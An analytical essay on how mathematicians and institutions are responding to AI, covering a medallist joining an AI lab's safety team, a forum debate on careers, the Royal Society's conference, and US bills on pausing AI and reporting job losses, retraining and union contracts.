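Tsimerman may have more influence through the medal than through his own research. He said he was trying to direct people into AI safety "because I have some publicity on me now." He had tried to influence public debate before, when he and Critch listed the ways AI could kill everyone. They explain that large institutions need some public support before they can act, and that they hoped the list would help create it. If Tsimerman persuades ten able people to change fields and each does half as much good as he does, he will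 have added five times his own contribution. Attention to a new medallist fades, so it made sense to speak out that week.

He could have done that from Toronto. He told the Toronto Star that for him the best place to work on safety was inside a laboratory that builds AI. There he has access to unreleased models and the people who train them, but he also lends his reputation to a company whose models he fears. Still, a few days after his announcement, he welcomed an open letter in which employees of leading AI companies called for the United States to develop the means to pause or slow AI.

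### Should mathematicians join AI companies?

In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an academic mathematician is more worried about colleagues who join AI companies for other reasons. The post describes leading researchers going to OpenAI without having thought about extinction "for five minutes". The mathematician wants somebody to reach them before they go, and thinks it would be much easier to talk them out of going than to turn them into safety researchers.

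Other forum members doubted that a purely negative message would work. One argued that people find it hard to admit that a problem is real unless they can see something to do about it. Their suggestions included research groups that already need mathematicians, work on enhancing human intelligence, and campaigning to stop anyone from building superintelligence. One had just opened a public collection of mathematical problems about AI safety. Claude and GPT had generated the problems, which fill more than 100 pages and cover eight research areas.

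Each suggestion met objections. Around 2012 to 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, tried to turn alignment into problems that would attract mathematicians, but it later mostly gave up on solving them in time. A working mathematician agreed with another commenter that many of the problems were either too vague or too hard. Another worry was that as more people enter the field, fewer of them will have thought carefully about which work helps and which makes things worse.

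That last possibility hardly arises in pure mathematics, where a failed proof leaves the problem no worse than before. But an employee of an AI company may make models both safer and more powerful. If a year of safety work does three units of good and a year of strengthening models does two units of harm, the good and harm she does cancel out when she spends 60 per cent of her time strengthening models. She does less harm than this if the company could easily have hired somebody as capable to strengthen its models, and less good if it could as easily have filled her safety post.

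Tsimerman joined a safety team because he was afraid of AI, so the advice to stay away applies less clearly to him than to a colleague hired to improve a model's reasoning. The advice looks right for that colleague, at least if she shares the author's fears. If she doesn't know what else to do, she could help repair her own profession, which needs no new training and is unlikely to hasten dangerous AI.

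Persuading people also has diminishing returns. The author had persuaded about 20 personal contacts that the chance of doom was above 5 per cent, mostly by stating an opinion and recommending a book. Reaching ten times as many would mean approaching people the author barely knew, which seemed riskier and less effective.

### What the Royal Society did

The Fellows had asked the Royal Society to use its authority, which is different from its staff time. At the meeting on 29 October, the organisers sought a "constructive path" forward, a phrase Luckhurst quotes, and the Society published a summary on 16 November.

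*The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), a post on computer scientist Richard DeMillo's blog Number 10, reproduces the Society's description of both. Speakers discussed AI in mathematical discovery and proof checking, the importance of human understanding, and the consequences for publishing, recognition, research culture and people early in their careers. The description doesn't mention catastrophe or an emergency.

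The Society's decision to organise the conference was reasonable, because few other bodies in Britain could have brought 300 mathematicians into one room to discuss what journals should reward. But this doesn't explain why it couldn't also respond to the Fellows' request. A public statement needs a few meetings and a draft, and the Society could have produced one without cancelling the conference.

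The Society had better reasons to hesitate. An academy loses some credibility when it declares an emergency, and people will listen to it less next time if the alarm proves false. The Fellows' own evidence also came from mathematics, while the harms they feared were in fields such as biology and computer security.

An inexpensive next step on this second difficulty would be to ask the Society's Fellows, who include biologists, engineers and computer scientists, how far progress in mathematics predicts danger in their own fields. Mathematicians can't answer that question alone, and a national academy is unusually well placed to put it to experts in all these fields. Such a study would probably add more than a second conference on mathematical publishing.

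### Which measures help whom

Legislators have even less room than academies. The United States Congress enacted fewer than 300 laws in 2023 and 2024, on every subject. The main proposals for AI help the two concerns in very different proportions:

| Measure | Effect on the risk of catastrophe | Effect on occupations | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause in developing stronger models | Gives researchers time to make AI safer | Delays further losses, but companies keep using existing models | Delays medicines, and costs jobs in AI and construction |
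| Independent evaluation | Can reveal dangerous abilities before a company releases a model | Small, unless evaluators also test which jobs it can do | Evaluators may miss what they don't look for |
| Retraining and income support | Small, unless mass unemployment would cost people their political influence | Helps people who have lost work | Doesn't restore the work itself |
| Rules on credit and disclosure | Some, if companies must reveal how they got a result | Protects authors and students | Doesn't keep anyone in a job |
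| Collective agreements | Almost none | Protect members' pay and credit | Usually leave out freelancers |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, belongs mainly to the first row. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. If it worked, it would reduce the risk of catastrophe and also protect professions from models that don't exist yet. It would do less for a young programmer whose employer has already stopped hiring because of current models.

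The bill's breadth is disputed. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI…* (2026) that it would reach systems people already use. If so, the breadth that Reason dislikes most is also what would help workers most. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Narrowing the bill this way would keep its protection against runaway self-improvement but remove most of its protection for translators, whose work is at risk from ordinary software.

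In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill aimed at workers, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor how AI had affected their jobs. They would have to count positions they had decided not to fill as well as layoffs, so the reports would include the slower hiring that has hurt young workers. The bill would do nothing about extinction and little directly for people who are out of work, but it would help a later Congress see who needs support.

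Legislators should also consider each bill's chance of passing. If a month of committee time gives a pause a 5 per cent chance of becoming law and a jobs bill a 60 per cent chance, the pause is the better use of the month only if it would do more than twelve times as much good. Many people who fear extinction would say it would do far more. A failed bill can also help a later one pass. Independent evaluation may be the best choice for someone who wants to reduce the risk soon, because most Americans already support safety standards and the law wouldn't have to settle whether to stop AI altogether. The ability to pause, which the AI companies' employees asked for, has a similar appeal because a government could build it now and argue later about when to use it.

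### What retraining and contracts can do

Governments often promise retraining, and there is some evidence that it works. From the 1960s, the American Trade Adjustment Assistance programme paid for training and extended unemployment benefits for people who had lost jobs to imports. Groups of workers had their applications assigned almost at random to officials, some of whom were more lenient than others. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), by the economist Benjamin Hyman, uses this to compare similar people who did and didn't receive help. Those who did earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, though by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year.

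That is a worthwhile gain, but it doesn't make up for the lasting losses that economists have found among displaced workers. The gain also depends on whether there is other work to train for. Someone who spends two years retraining as a bookkeeper will have wasted that time if AI takes over bookkeeping soon afterward.

Workers can sometimes protect themselves without taking up legislators' time. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Under the contract it won, studios can't treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and they must disclose when material they give a writer was generated by AI. AI-generated text also doesn't count as source material, so a studio can't argue that a writer hired to fix an AI-generated script only adapted existing work and deserves less credit.

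The contract protected writers' credit and pay without banning AI, which they could use if the studio agreed. It didn't settle whether companies could train models on writers' scripts. It also did nothing to prevent a catastrophe, but the writers used their own time and savings, so they didn't divert resources from efforts to prevent one.

Mathematicians can't easily copy the screenwriters, who could withhold scripts that the studios needed. OpenAI doesn't employ most of the mathematicians it affects, and it would go on proving theorems if they all stopped working. They could refuse to advise the company or check its results, which would at least deprive it of some prestige. Freelance translators are in an even weaker position, because American competition law can treat self-employed people who jointly set their prices as an illegal cartel. Collective agreements therefore work best for people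 who already have some bargaining power, and legislation may be needed to protect those with the least.

### Where one rule serves both concerns, and where they conflict

Disclosure could help with both concerns more than it usually does. The recommendations on disclosure and citation in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* would protect the people whose ideas a model has reused. A law could also make companies reveal how they got a major result, including their failed attempts. Historians of mathematics would then know whom to credit, and governments would have a better idea of how fast AI was improving.

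Access to AI is a harder case. Giving everyone powerful models that they can download and run themselves would make research fairer and mathematicians less dependent on a few companies. But a company can't recall a model once people have copied it, and a criminal can remove its safeguards, so releasing it could also make a biological attack easier. Governments can partly avoid this conflict by paying for open proof-checking software, which is harmless, and for supervised access to the strongest models, though mathematicians would still need somebody else's permission to use those models.

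The two concerns can also conflict over money. If a government pays displaced workers from a tax on AI profits, a pause in AI development will reduce its income while it still has people to support. Ministers and the workers would then have a reason to oppose the pause. A government that wanted to be able to pause development and still support workers would pay for at least part of the support from general taxation.

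Displaced workers would be better off if income support had its own bill, separate from a pause in AI development, unless combining the two clearly attracts more supporters than it drives away. A combined bill might save time and could win votes from people who care about only one of the measures. But if the pause has a 5 per cent chance of passing and income support has a 60 per cent chance, combining them may leave workers without support because too few legislators will vote for the pause.
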